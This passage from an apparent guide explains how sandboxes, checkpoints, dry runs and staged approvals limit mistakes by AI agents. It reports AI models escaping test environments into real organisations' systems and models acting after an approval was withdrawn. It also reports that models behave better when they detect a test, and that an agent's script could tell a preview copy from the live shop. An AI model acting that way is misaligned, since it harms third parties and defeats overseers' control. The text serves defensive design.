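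Shared services cause the same problem even when the agent has permission to use them. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to buy one laptop for a school and compares two suppliers in separate branches. A poorly designed system could let it pay both. The paper's solution is to send every tool call through trusted software that records approvals and payments outside the branches, where the agent can't alter them. The record of a payment then remains even if the branch that made it is discarded.

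Network access is harder to judge because many tasks need some of it. Sun and colleagues allow requests that only look something up. They allow requests that change something if the recipient is also in an isolated environment, or if an intermediary can hold the request until the merge, which is a form of staging. Their aim was to protect the host's data from changes, and they explicitly did not address secrecy. An agent that can read the customer list and request any web page could still leak customers' details, and deleting the copy would not undo the leak. The shop should therefore limit the copy's network access to the few addresses the task requires and replace real customer data with invented records where it can.

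### Checking that the isolation works

A team can wrongly believe that an environment is isolated. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a practice system. According to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026), the instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, and Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments supplied by third parties.

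Anthropic found the incidents only through a review, which it began after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. The three incidents involved six of those runs, four of which affected the same organisation, and the earliest incident took place in April, according to Willison (2026).

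Six runs in 141,000 is about one in 23,500, but a shop can't use this as an estimate of its own risk. The exercise required the models in these tests to try to break into systems, which a shop's agent normally isn't asked to do. But a shop's sandbox may be configured worse and have nobody reviewing its logs. The detection lag is a more useful figure. About three months passed between the first incident and the disclosure, far longer than Replit's seven-day recovery window. Deleting the test environments would not have undone anything in the three organisations' systems.

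Before giving the agent the shop's sandbox, the owner can test it by trying, from inside, to open an unapproved web page, connect to the live database and ask the payment company for a list of real refunds. All three attempts should fail. The shop should repeat the test whenever the settings change, and keep a log of outgoing connections where the agent can't edit it.

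## Checkpoints: saving state and restoring it without losing later work

With a sandbox alone, the owner can only keep or discard all of the agent's work. Checkpoints let the owner keep part of it. If the shop's agent spends an hour rebuilding the checkout page and breaks it in the last ten minutes, the owner can return to a copy saved after fifty minutes. Checkpoints also help with changes to the live system, such as updates to customer records, where there is no working copy to discard.

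### What to save together

The agent's work leaves state in at least four places: the website's files, the database, any running programs, and the agent's conversation, which is the record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads before each step. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University laboratory, adds the state of the command-line session, such as background jobs.

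These parts depend on each other, so restoring only one can leave the system in a worse state than before. Suppose the agent renames a database column from "phone" to "mobile", changes the website's code to match, and starts a test server that loads the new code into memory.

| What the owner restores | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Files only | The old code looks for "phone", which the database no longer has, while the test server may keep running the new code from memory |
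| Database only | The new code looks for "mobile", which the database no longer has |
| Running programs only | The server has the old code in memory but finds new files on the disk and a new column in the database |
| Conversation only | The agent has no record of the change and may try to make it again |

Common agent frameworks make the "files only" mistake of undoing file edits with Git but leaving running programs as they are, according to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring agents' sandboxes. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system with a similar purpose, tested restoring only the conversation. On programming and command-line tasks, recovery was correct in 8 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for the Crab system.

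If software copies the files and then copies a program's memory two seconds later, the program may have changed a file in between, and the two copies won't match. DeltaBox avoids this by waiting to take a checkpoint until the agent has finished an action and is idle. A checkpoint can be restored only once every part of it is complete. During a restore, DeltaBox switches the files back before it lets the restored program continue.

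### What two products save

Replit's checkpoints differ a good deal from those in Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes the Hermes checkpoints.

| | Replit | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On | Off |
| When it saves | At milestones, such as a finished feature, and before fixes for critical problems | Before the agent edits a file or runs a listed destructive command, at most once per folder in each turn |
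| Files | Yes | Yes, except those over 10 megabytes and some folders |
| Database | Saved, but restored only on request | Not listed |
| Running programs | Not listed | Not listed |
| Conversation | Returns to the checkpoint | Usually loses its last turn |

Replit's rollback leaves the database alone by default, which protects recent data but can produce the mismatch in the "files only" row above. If the agent has changed the structure of the development database, the customer should probably include that database in the rollback. Because Replit saves checkpoints at milestones, the nearest one may predate the whole feature when the agent breaks something halfway through it. Customers who go back too far can move forward again, as long as they haven't made new changes in the meantime.

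Hermes saves more often, but its protection has several gaps. Its list of destructive commands includes deleting, moving and overwriting files, but not running a script, so a script that deletes files could start without a fresh checkpoint. If saving fails, the agent's action goes ahead anyway, which is unsafe for a shop that relies on the checkpoint. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme requires the software to confirm the copy before the action goes ahead. Hermes also takes no checkpoints when the agent works inside a container, so an owner who follows the usual advice to isolate the agent loses this protection and needs to save the container itself.

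### Full and incremental snapshots

The simplest checkpoint, a full snapshot, copies everything each time. It is easy to restore but wasteful, because an agent usually changes little between steps. Dong and colleagues found that an average step in software repair tasks changed 12.2 percent of the agent's process memory and about 0.005 percent of the sandbox's files.

An incremental snapshot saves only what has changed since the previous one. For files, DeltaBox builds on the Linux overlay described earlier, in which an upper layer collects changes and the layer below stays intact. To make a checkpoint, it freezes the upper layer and puts an empty one on top:

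1. The agent edits the catalogue page, and the change goes into layer 1.
2. DeltaBox makes checkpoint A by freezing layer 1 and adding layer 2.
3. The agent edits the checkout page, and the change goes into layer 2.
4. DeltaBox makes checkpoint B by freezing layer 2 and adding layer 3.
5. The agent breaks the checkout page again in layer 3.

DeltaBox returns to B by dropping layer 3 and putting a new empty layer above layer 2. It returns to A by dropping layer 2 as well. Neither operation copies files, so switching takes the same time however far back the owner goes. The standard Linux overlay can't change its layers while programs have files open. Restarting the agent's working process to close those files took 0.4 to 17 seconds in Dong and colleagues' tests. Their modified overlay switches in 0.19 milliseconds without a restart.

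The disadvantage of incremental snapshots is that each one depends on those before it. If the shop deleted layer 1 to save space, checkpoint B would lose the catalogue edit. DeltaBox therefore keeps a saved change as long as the agent might still return to a checkpoint that depends on it.

### Saving a running program

A program's state includes its memory, its open files and its position in the code. CRIU, a widely used Linux tool, writes all of this to disk and can later rebuild the program from it. *Planarian* (2026), another system for managing agents' state, combines CRIU with a file system that makes its own copy-on-write snapshots. It also keeps CRIU's snapshots incremental after a restore, so the next checkpoint doesn't have to be a full one.

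A faster method is to fork the program, meaning the operating system makes a second copy of it. The two copies share memory by copy-on-write, much as a working copy shares files with the original. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the agent's process and freezes the copy. To restore, it forks the frozen copy and lets the new process run. DeltaBox also saves a CRIU snapshot in the background, in case it has to remove the frozen copy to free memory. Without limits on these copies, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. Forking is unsuitable when the agent is running several threads or child processes, so DeltaBox then uses the CRIU snapshot instead.

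Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five alternatives by replaying recorded runs in which an agent tried different fixes to a program and repeatedly returned to earlier states. The table shows three of the alternatives.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 milliseconds | 1.86 milliseconds |
| E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine | 1,072 milliseconds | 425 milliseconds |
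| CubeSandbox, which also saves a whole virtual machine | 840 milliseconds | 644 milliseconds |
| Copying the files and repeating every earlier action | 313 milliseconds | 14,221 milliseconds |

DeltaBox saves state while the agent waits for the language model to reply, so saving doesn't delay the agent. Restoring took 9.29 milliseconds when DeltaBox had to use the CRIU snapshot. Saving and restoring took up 1 to 2 percent of the total running time with DeltaBox, compared with 41.5 percent with E2B and 46.3 percent with CubeSandbox.

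The developers made these measurements themselves, on a task that saves and restores about 27 times per run. The speed matters most to AI companies that train agents or have them search through many alternatives. A shop owner who restores something once a month can easily wait a second or even fifteen. DeltaBox restores files in the task's own folder but not elsewhere on the machine, and it does not undo changes on remote services.

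### Skipping checkpoints that save nothing new

Crab saves time by making fewer checkpoints. Wu and colleagues found that more than 75 percent of an agent's turns produced nothing needed for recovery. Crab monitors how each turn affects the operating system to decide whether to skip the checkpoint, save only the files, or make a full checkpoint. It reduced the volume of checkpoint data by up to 87 percent and kept total running time within 1.9 percent of a run without failures.

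Daytona, a sandbox provider, gives an example of 100 turns by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Crab saved nothing after 87 of them, only the files after five, and everything after eight. Searching the code for a word needs no checkpoint, but upgrading a software package does because it changes files. A program that keeps running may also need its memory saved.

DeltaBox has an optional feature with the same purpose, which skips a checkpoint when every command in an action is on a list of read-only commands. Watching the effects of commands, as Crab does, seems safer than relying on their names, because a command's name doesn't settle what it will do, just as a tool's name doesn't settle its reversibility class. In case the list is wrong, DeltaBox still saves the files if any have changed.

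Crab also guards against repeated payments after a restore. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a paper on the rules that checkpoint software should follow, Crab gives the restored agent the saved results of its completed actions so that it doesn't repeat those actions.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving too rarely loses more work after a failure. A classical rule balances the two. Let C be the time a checkpoint takes, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. The share of time spent on saving is C/T. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it loses T/2 of work, and the share of time lost to failures is T/(2M). The total is

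C/T + T/(2M),

which is smallest when the two parts are equal:

T = √(2CM).

If a checkpoint takes 2 seconds and the system fails once an hour, the rule gives an interval of T = √(2 × 2 × 3,600) = 120 seconds. The shop would then lose about 3.3 percent of its time, half to saving and half to repeating work. Saving every 30 seconds would raise the loss to 7.1 percent, and saving every ten minutes would raise it to 8.7 percent. With a checkpoint as fast as DeltaBox's, the interval falls to about 9 seconds, which is often shorter than a single step of the agent, so the shop might as well save after every step that changes something.

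The rule was designed for crashes, and it assumes that someone notices a failure immediately and that the latest checkpoint is good. Inspect, a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses checkpoints this way. For example, it can save a test of an AI model every three turns and resume from the latest checkpoint after a crash.

When an agent makes a mistake and keeps working, the latest checkpoints contain the mistake. Suppose the shop saves a checkpoint every two minutes, and the owner takes two hours to discover that the agent marked the wrong lamp's orders. The 60 checkpoints made since the error can't undo it, so the shop must keep at least 61 to be certain that one predates the mistake. Hermes keeps 20 per project by default, which would cover only about 40 minutes if its agent changed files every two minutes.

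To protect against mistakes found a week later, a shop could keep every checkpoint from the last two hours and one per hour from the rest of the week, about 226 in total instead of 5,040. Undoing a mistake more than two hours old would then erase up to an extra hour of work. If the snapshots are incremental, the software must merge each deleted checkpoint's changes into the next one it keeps.

Saving more often does little to reduce the loss from a mistake that takes two hours to find. A full restore discards those two hours of work plus, on average, half the interval between checkpoints, which is one minute at the rate above. Cutting the interval to ten seconds would reduce the loss by only 55 seconds. To lose less, the shop has to find mistakes sooner or keep the later work when it restores.

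### Going back with a lesson

The agent itself can also use checkpoints to recover from a dead end. Returning to an earlier state erases its record of the failure, however, so the agent may repeat the mistake. Two research systems therefore restore the agent's environment and conversation but keep a note about what went wrong.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent two additional tools. One lists earlier checkpoints, each with a summary of what happened next. The other lets the agent choose a checkpoint and write a note to its restored self, for example about an assumption that turned out to be false. The software then restores the files and the conversation to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

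In one test of AgentRewind, the agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. After the repairs, it ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on from there could not recreate them exactly. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the files but lost its repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before cataloguing, kept the repairs, and used the right setting.

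Zhuang and colleagues tested four strategies on 82 engineering tasks, using two OpenAI models. After each attempt, a checking program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Restart from the beginning with notes on earlier failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
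| Continue, with a small AI model blocking actions it judges unsafe | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

They then tested AgentRewind on GPT-5.4 with parts removed, to see which ones mattered. Success fell to 65.9 percent when the agent kept its full conversation, to 51.2 percent without the note, and to 43.9 percent when the software restored the conversation but left the files changed. The last two results are worse than the 62.2 percent for an agent that never went back, so a partial rollback can be more harmful than none.

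The gains may be smaller in practice. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82 tasks themselves, with help from an AI model, and many tasks contain steps that the usual tools cannot reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks from other researchers, the agent completed 83.1 percent with AgentRewind and 78.7 percent when it simply continued. The agent also had a program that reliably detected its failures, while the shop's agent would have no comparable way to find out that it had picked the wrong lamp.

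*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies less on the agent to notice that it is stuck. A language model reviews the agent's progress at intervals, and sooner if the last review found signs of trouble. If the review leads to a rollback, the system identifies the stretch of work that probably contains the error and restores the latest checkpoint in that stretch without the problem, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.

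The note may record the goal, facts about how the environment behaves, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. The system leaves out claims about the current state, because the rollback may have made them false. In the shop, "the payment company's test service rejects orders without a postcode" would still be true after a rollback, but "the checkout page now asks for a postcode" might not be.

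Yu and colleagues compared their method with five others on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require research tools. These are average success rates across the three types of task.

| Model | Yu and colleagues' method | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 47.0 percent | 43.9 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 percent | 62.9 percent |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.5 percent | 73.5 percent |

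The best alternative for DeepSeek-V3 was an ordinary agent with no recovery method. For the two Qwen models, it was Reflexion, which gives the agent written feedback on its failures without restoring an earlier state. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the full method succeeded 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for notes alone and 69.4 percent for rollback alone.

Rolling back more often did not improve results. GA-Rollback, one of the five alternatives, rolled back about three times per science task, while Yu and colleagues' method did so about once. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback averaged 47.7 percent across the three sets of tasks, compared with 62.9 percent for the ordinary agent.

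Both systems depend on an AI model to diagnose its own failure or that of another copy. If the diagnosis is wrong, the agent carries a wrong lesson into its next attempt. The agent at Replit, for instance, might have wrongly noted that databases cannot be rolled back. Neither system undoes emails or payments, and an agent could repeat an email or payment from the abandoned attempt if its note doesn't mention it. The protected record that Zheng and colleagues proposed for the laptop purchase would guard against such repeats.

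### Restoring after other people have worked

When an agent is working alone in a sandbox, a rollback can discard everything after the checkpoint without harm. On a live website, a rollback may also erase what customers and employees have done since the checkpoint. In Replit, a rollback removes all later changes to the project, whoever made them.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The simplest puts back the whole saved file. A guarded restore does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise leaves it for a person to handle. A three-way merge compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, as it was just after, and as it is now. It puts back the original text wherever the agent's text is still in place, and keeps changes other people have made elsewhere in the file.

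They tried each method on four versions of a short file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole-file restore | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Undid the edit | Undid the edit | Undid the edit |
| Someone changed another paragraph | Erased the later work | Left the file alone | Undid the edit and kept the later work |
| Someone changed the same line | Erased the later work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

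All four versions gave the same result in every case. Whole-file restoration therefore erased the later work all eight times there was any. The files were small, and nobody edited them during the restore, so the experiment doesn't show how well merging works on a busy system. Edits that don't overlap can still contradict each other, as with the old price on the new catalogue page.

Hermes uses a guarded restore by default. It records a fingerprint of each file that the agent writes with its editing tools, and a rollback skips any file that no longer matches its fingerprint. This keeps the owner's own edits, but it also keeps any agent mistake in the same file. Hermes doesn't appear to record fingerprints for files that the agent changes through the command line, so a rollback could treat those changes as the owner's and leave them in place. Hermes prints a list of skipped files after a rollback,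 which is worth checking for agent changes that remain.

### Exceptions in Git and SQLite

Git and databases have their own undo commands, but these also fail in some situations. Waghmare and Sufi tested several such situations, with two variants of each.

In Git, a commit is a saved version of the project. The usual way to undo one is a soft reset, which moves the project's history back by one version and leaves the files on disk alone. This method worked for ordinary commits, but when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge between two branches, the reset lost the markers Git uses to recognize that a merge is under way. The files looked right, but Git would have recorded the next commit as an ordinary one, with no link to the second branch.

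The reset was more harmful when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's. Going back one version then removed the colleague's commit from the history and kept the agent's. The colleague's file survived on disk, but someone would have had to commit it again. A guard prevented this by first checking whether the agent's commit was still the newest.

SQLite is a small database that many programs use. When an agent had created a table, deleting it restored the database, except that tables with automatic numbering left behind an empty internal table. If someone had added a row to the table in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared the database before and after would have passed. A recovery test needs to check that later work has survived as well as that the mistake is gone.

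SQLite's own rollback command had no effect on the agent's updates, because the tool had already committed them when it reported back. What did work was a new update that applied only if the agent's value was still there. For the wrong lamp, the shop could run this command for each of the forty orders, using the status it had saved beforehand:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE id = 1182 AND status = 'recalled';`

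If the order's status is still "recalled", the command restores the old status. If an employee has since changed it to "returned", the command matches nothing and the employee's change remains. The command doesn't affect new orders or changes to other orders, and a person needs to review only the orders that didn't match.

### Selective undo and replay

Conditional updates work when the mistake has stayed where the agent made it, but often it has spread. For example, if the agent entered a wrong exchange rate, the shop's software may have used it to calculate hundreds of prices, and correcting the rate would not correct those prices.

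Researchers worked on this problem before there were AI agents. Aaron Brown and David Patterson built an email server that logged its users' requests (*Undo for Operators*, 2003). If the person running the server made a mistake, they could return the whole system to an earlier state, repair the problem, and have the server repeat the logged requests. This preserved the users' later work while removing the effects of the mistake.

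Repeating everything can take a long time. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim et al., 2010) describes a system that cleans up after a break-in by repeating only the actions it needs to. The system records which actions read or changed which data. To remove an attacker's change, it restores the affected data and reruns the legitimate actions that used that data. If a rerun action gives the same result as before, the system doesn't have to rerun the actions that depended on that result.

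To correct the exchange rate, the shop would restore the old rate, recalculate the prices that depended on it, and leave everything else alone. This requires a log that shows which prices used the rate, and the shop has to start keeping it before anything goes wrong. The log should also record the agent's exact actions rather than its instructions, because a language model may carry out the same instructions differently the second time.

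Replay can also contradict what people have already seen. A customer may have bought a lamp for £30 at the wrong exchange rate, and the replay would record the sale at £40. The shop can't simply charge the extra £10, so someone has to decide whether to honour the old price. Other consequences, such as an employee's phone call to a customer whose order was marked "recalled", never enter the log.

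## Dry runs: seeing the effects before they happen

With a dry run, the owner can stop a mistake before it reaches anyone, whereas a restore comes after the mistake, and sometimes after customers have acted on it.

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to cut the prices of 40 desk lamps by 10 percent. The shop sells 4,000 products, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the condition selecting the lamps. A preview that counts the changed prices would expose the error by showing 4,000 instead of 40. How the software produces the preview determines what else the owner can learn from it.

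### Ways to produce a preview

Some tools have a built-in preview. HashiCorp's Terraform, for example, sets up servers and other online infrastructure from a written description. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the preview reads the current state of existing infrastructure, compares it with the description, and lists the changes that would make them match. Users can skip the reading step to save time, but the plan may then be wrong. Some values, such as a randomly generated name, don't exist until the real run, and HashiCorp's sample output marks them "known after apply".

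For a dry run, Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, carries out almost the whole request. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the server checks the request, lets add-on programs modify it, merges it with existing settings and returns the result, but doesn't save it. A preview on the user's own computer would miss much of this, because the server fills in default values and add-ons can overwrite other values, as Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains. Because add-ons can also have side effects, the server rejects a dry run if the request would reach an add-on that doesn't support them. The result still leaves out whatever other programs would do in response to the saved change.

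For a tool without a preview, software can run the action in a copy, such as a copy-on-write workspace, and compare the copy before and after. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command line for language models that summarises every file a script adds, deletes or modifies. Its design changes the real files and keeps the old versions for undo, but the same comparison works on a copy. The comparison shows what the script did, including anything its author didn't intend. It misses the effects of calls to outside services, which the *NaSh* design blocks unless the user gives permission.

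A database can preview a change to its own records inside a transaction. The software starts the transaction, runs the agent's command, reads the changed rows and then cancels the transaction, which restores the old values. Because the command runs on live data, the count of changed rows is exact at that moment. However, the database may lock those rows until the cancellation, so the preview should be short. The preview also leaves out anything that happens only after a commit. If the command makes the database contact an outside service, cancelling won't undo that.

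A language model can also simulate a tool. An early example is ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), which Kang and colleagues describe as emulating tool calls before anyone deploys the agent. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent about to click "Purchase". The agent first has a model predict the next page, and changes its plan if the predicted page shows an unintended charge.

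Simulation doesn't touch the live site, so it suits services that have no test version, but the result is a guess. In *EnvACE* (2026), a system for training agents, the simulator works from the tool's description, the details of the call, the conversation and, where available, earlier real results. None of these would normally include the shop's full product table, so a simulator could easily report 40 changed prices because the owner had asked for 40.

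### From preview to change

The cancelled transaction suits the price cut best, because the owner needs a count from live data. The shop could proceed as follows.

1. The agent submits its command. The software runs it in a transaction, records the old and new price of every product it changes, and cancels.
2. The software compares this list with limits the owner set beforehand, for example 50 products and a 15 percent change in price. The list has 4,000 products, so the software rejects it and gives the agent the reason.
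3. The agent corrects the command. The new preview lists 40 products, and the software shows the owner their names with the old and new prices.
4. The owner approves the list, and the software stores it where the agent can't edit it.
5. The software applies the stored list in a single transaction, with one command for each product:

`UPDATE products SET price = 27.00 WHERE id = 311 AND price = 30.00;`

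6. If any command finds that the old price has changed, the software cancels the whole transaction and makes a new preview.

The list contains final prices because "reduce by 10 percent" is dangerous to repeat. If the software ran that command twice after a network error, the lamps would be 19 percent cheaper. If it applied the stored list twice, the second run would match nothing and leave the prices unchanged.

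The limit in step 2 catches a change to 4,000 products even if the owner is tired or away. It should count changes across the whole task, since an agent could otherwise change all 4,000 in a hundred batches of 40. The limit doesn't check which products are changed, so the owner still has to read the names to confirm that these are the right 40 lamps.

Terraform supports a similar procedure, in which a user saves a plan to a file and later has Terraform carry it out. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* warns that Terraform treats passing it the file as approval and doesn't prompt for confirmation, even before deleting something. A business that wants a person to approve the plan must therefore stop the agent from running `terraform apply` itself. If the command is run without a saved plan, Terraform makes a new one, which may differ from the plan someone reviewed earlier.

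### Effects the preview misses

Suppose the shop's customers can ask for an email when a product becomes cheaper. Every ten minutes, a separate program checks for reduced prices and emails the subscribers. The dry run cancels its transaction before that program can read the new prices, so the owner sees 40 price changes and no emails. If each lamp has 25 subscribers, the program sends 1,000 emails after the owner approves the change and it takes effect.

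| Type of preview | Price changes | Alert emails |
|---|---|---|
| The shop software's own preview | All, if the software calculates them from live data | Only if its developers included them |
| Run in a copy of the shop | All, but based on data that may be old | Yes, if the copy also runs the alert program and sends its mail to a test inbox |
| Cancelled transaction | All, exact at that moment | None |
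| Simulation by a language model | A guess | Perhaps, if the tool's description mentions them |

The agent's command doesn't mention email, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help the owner. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem that agents add to the familiar weaknesses of permission screens: the information needed to judge an action may be somewhere else. If, for example, the shop's inventory of tools and their effects lists the alerts, the software can count the subscribers and add "1,000 customers will receive an email" to the preview.

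Software may help build the inventory. According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), Contract2Tool infers a tool's effects from its documentation and from records of the system before and after earlier calls. Those records would show the alerts only if they included the mail server. Some harms appear only when several calls are combined, which is a reason to review a whole task before it commits, as Chen and colleagues do in Cordon.

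### When the preview is out of date

An approval has to be right both when the owner gives it and when the software acts on it. *Approved Too Late* (2026) makes this distinction for approvals by AI reviewers. The software therefore has to check for later changes just before it applies the list, as with merging a working copy.

Terraform uses serial numbers to detect when a saved plan is out of date. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each new record of the infrastructure's state gets a higher serial number, and a saved plan contains the number of the record it was based on. Terraform won't apply the plan unless that number matches the latest one. A change someone makes by hand, outside Terraform, doesn't create a new record, so this comparison alone wouldn't detect it.

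Version checks also refuse many plans that are still safe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, 2026) compared three kinds of check on sixteen infrastructure operations in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They changed something just before each write. The table shows how often each check refused an action when the change was harmless.

| The check refuses if | Refusals after harmless changes |
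|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100 percent |
| The record's version number has changed | 80 percent |
| A condition for the action's safety no longer holds | 0 percent |

None of the three let an unsafe write through in the main tests. The researchers then tried five dangers that the safety conditions didn't cover, and the check on conditions missed all five. The shop's update has the same weakness, because it confirms that a lamp still costs £30 but not that the lamp is still on sale. The owner could add that condition, or use the stricter version check for rare, important changes.

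The check and the write also have to happen in one step. When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, and the researchers forced a change in between, 45.5 percent of the actions ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. The software should also take the version number from its own record rather than from the language model's request. When the check used the number the model had written in its request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe write, because the models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen. Using the software's record led to no unsafe writes. The models were small, and larger ones may copy the number more accurately, but the shop has no reason to depend on that.

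Files need a similar precaution. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 code edits in 224 files. When someone had inserted a single line since the agent read the file, edits that located text by line number corrupted 99.1 percent of files without an error message. Edits that quoted the text to replace failed cleanly. A plan to edit the shop's website should therefore quote the old text.

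### Tying an approval to one exact action

Even when nothing is out of date, a product may run something other than what the user approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published and corrected security faults of this type in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent product. In twelve, the approval never covered what ran. For example, one product displayed a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, as when a user approved a script and the product then ran a rewritten version. The paper includes only faults that fit this description, so the count doesn't show how common they are.

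His remedy is to check, at the moment of commit, that a single approval covers the exact action, has not been withdrawn, and depended on facts that still hold. Suppose the owner approves a price list, an employee revises it, and the owner approves the revised list but then withdraws that approval. Her approval of the old list still stands. If software checked separately for a valid approval and for an approval that matches the current list, both checks would pass, although the owner hasn't authorised the current list.

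The agent can't be left to do this check. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed partway through. The models' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Without a notice that something had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, the figures fell to one and zero. Two weaker models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-7B, still went ahead in 10 and 15 runs. Giving the agents a tool for checking the approval was less reliable than a notice. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always used the tool, but Sonnet usually didn't and went ahead without authority in 22 runs. When the service receiving the change checked the approval itself, no unauthorised change got through.

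### Reviewers who approve without reading

A preview is useful only if somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the product's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

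Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. But other researchers have found high approval rates too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's requests as it worked approved 40.3 percent (96 of 238) of those that went beyond its task.

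*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on files. A dry run can show a list of effects instead of the command, which should help more with uninformative prompts than with automatic approval.

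A list of effects can also be too long to read. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. For the price cut, the owner might see "40 prices, restorable; 1,000 emails, not restorable" above the full list.

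*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks rarely, because a dangerous request may arrive after the reviewer has approved three hundred harmless ones. The shop's procedure asks for approval once for all 40 prices, and the row limit rejects the worst plans without asking.

Claude Code users do seem to look harder at plans. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, though they may often do so because they want a different approach, not because they noticed a danger. These plans are also not dry runs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a Plan Mode in which Claude states what it intends to do, but nothing calculates the effects. The shop's agent could plan to discount 40 lamps and then, by mistake, write a command that discounts 4,000 products.

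The owner can check her review habits by timing each review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats it as a warning sign if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated requests take no longer to review than simple ones.

### Agents that recognise a preview

An agent may complete a whole task in a copy of the system, have the result checked, and still act differently when asked to repeat the task on the live system. A language model doesn't reliably repeat its own work, and the live data may also lead it to other choices.

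The agent may also recognise that it is working in a copy. Researchers have found that language models can often tell a test from real use, and that some behave better when they believe they are being tested. A copy of the shop has many clues, such as invented customers and payment keys that move no money. So good behaviour in the copy is weak evidence of what the agent will do with real customers, whether or not it means to deceive anyone.

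Applying the stored list avoids both problems because the agent makes no decisions after the approval. The agent also gains nothing by behaving well only in previews, because the software applies the list it submitted. It can still submit a harmful list that looks harmless, and only the limits and the owner's review can catch that.

This works only if the list consists of results, such as a product number and a price. If the owner approves a script instead, the script can check which database it is connected to and behave differently in the copy and in the live shop. For tasks that can't be reduced to a list of results, such as installing new software, the owner needs to have someone read the script and to take a checkpoint before running it.

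## Staged commits and delayed execution

The price cut was easy to control because the owner could approve a list of numbers and have software apply it. Many tasks can't be reduced to such a list. For the lamp recall, the agent has to edit web pages, mark orders, request refunds and write forty emails. With a staged commit, the agent does all of this once while software holds back the results. The owner then checks the exact changes and messages that will go out, so the agent doesn't need a second run, in which it could act differently.

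### From request to release

Cordon (Chen et al.) divides a staged commit into three phases: prepare, validate, and commit or abort. The shop could apply them to the recall as follows.

1. The agent edits the website and marks the orders. The software makes these changes in a working copy.
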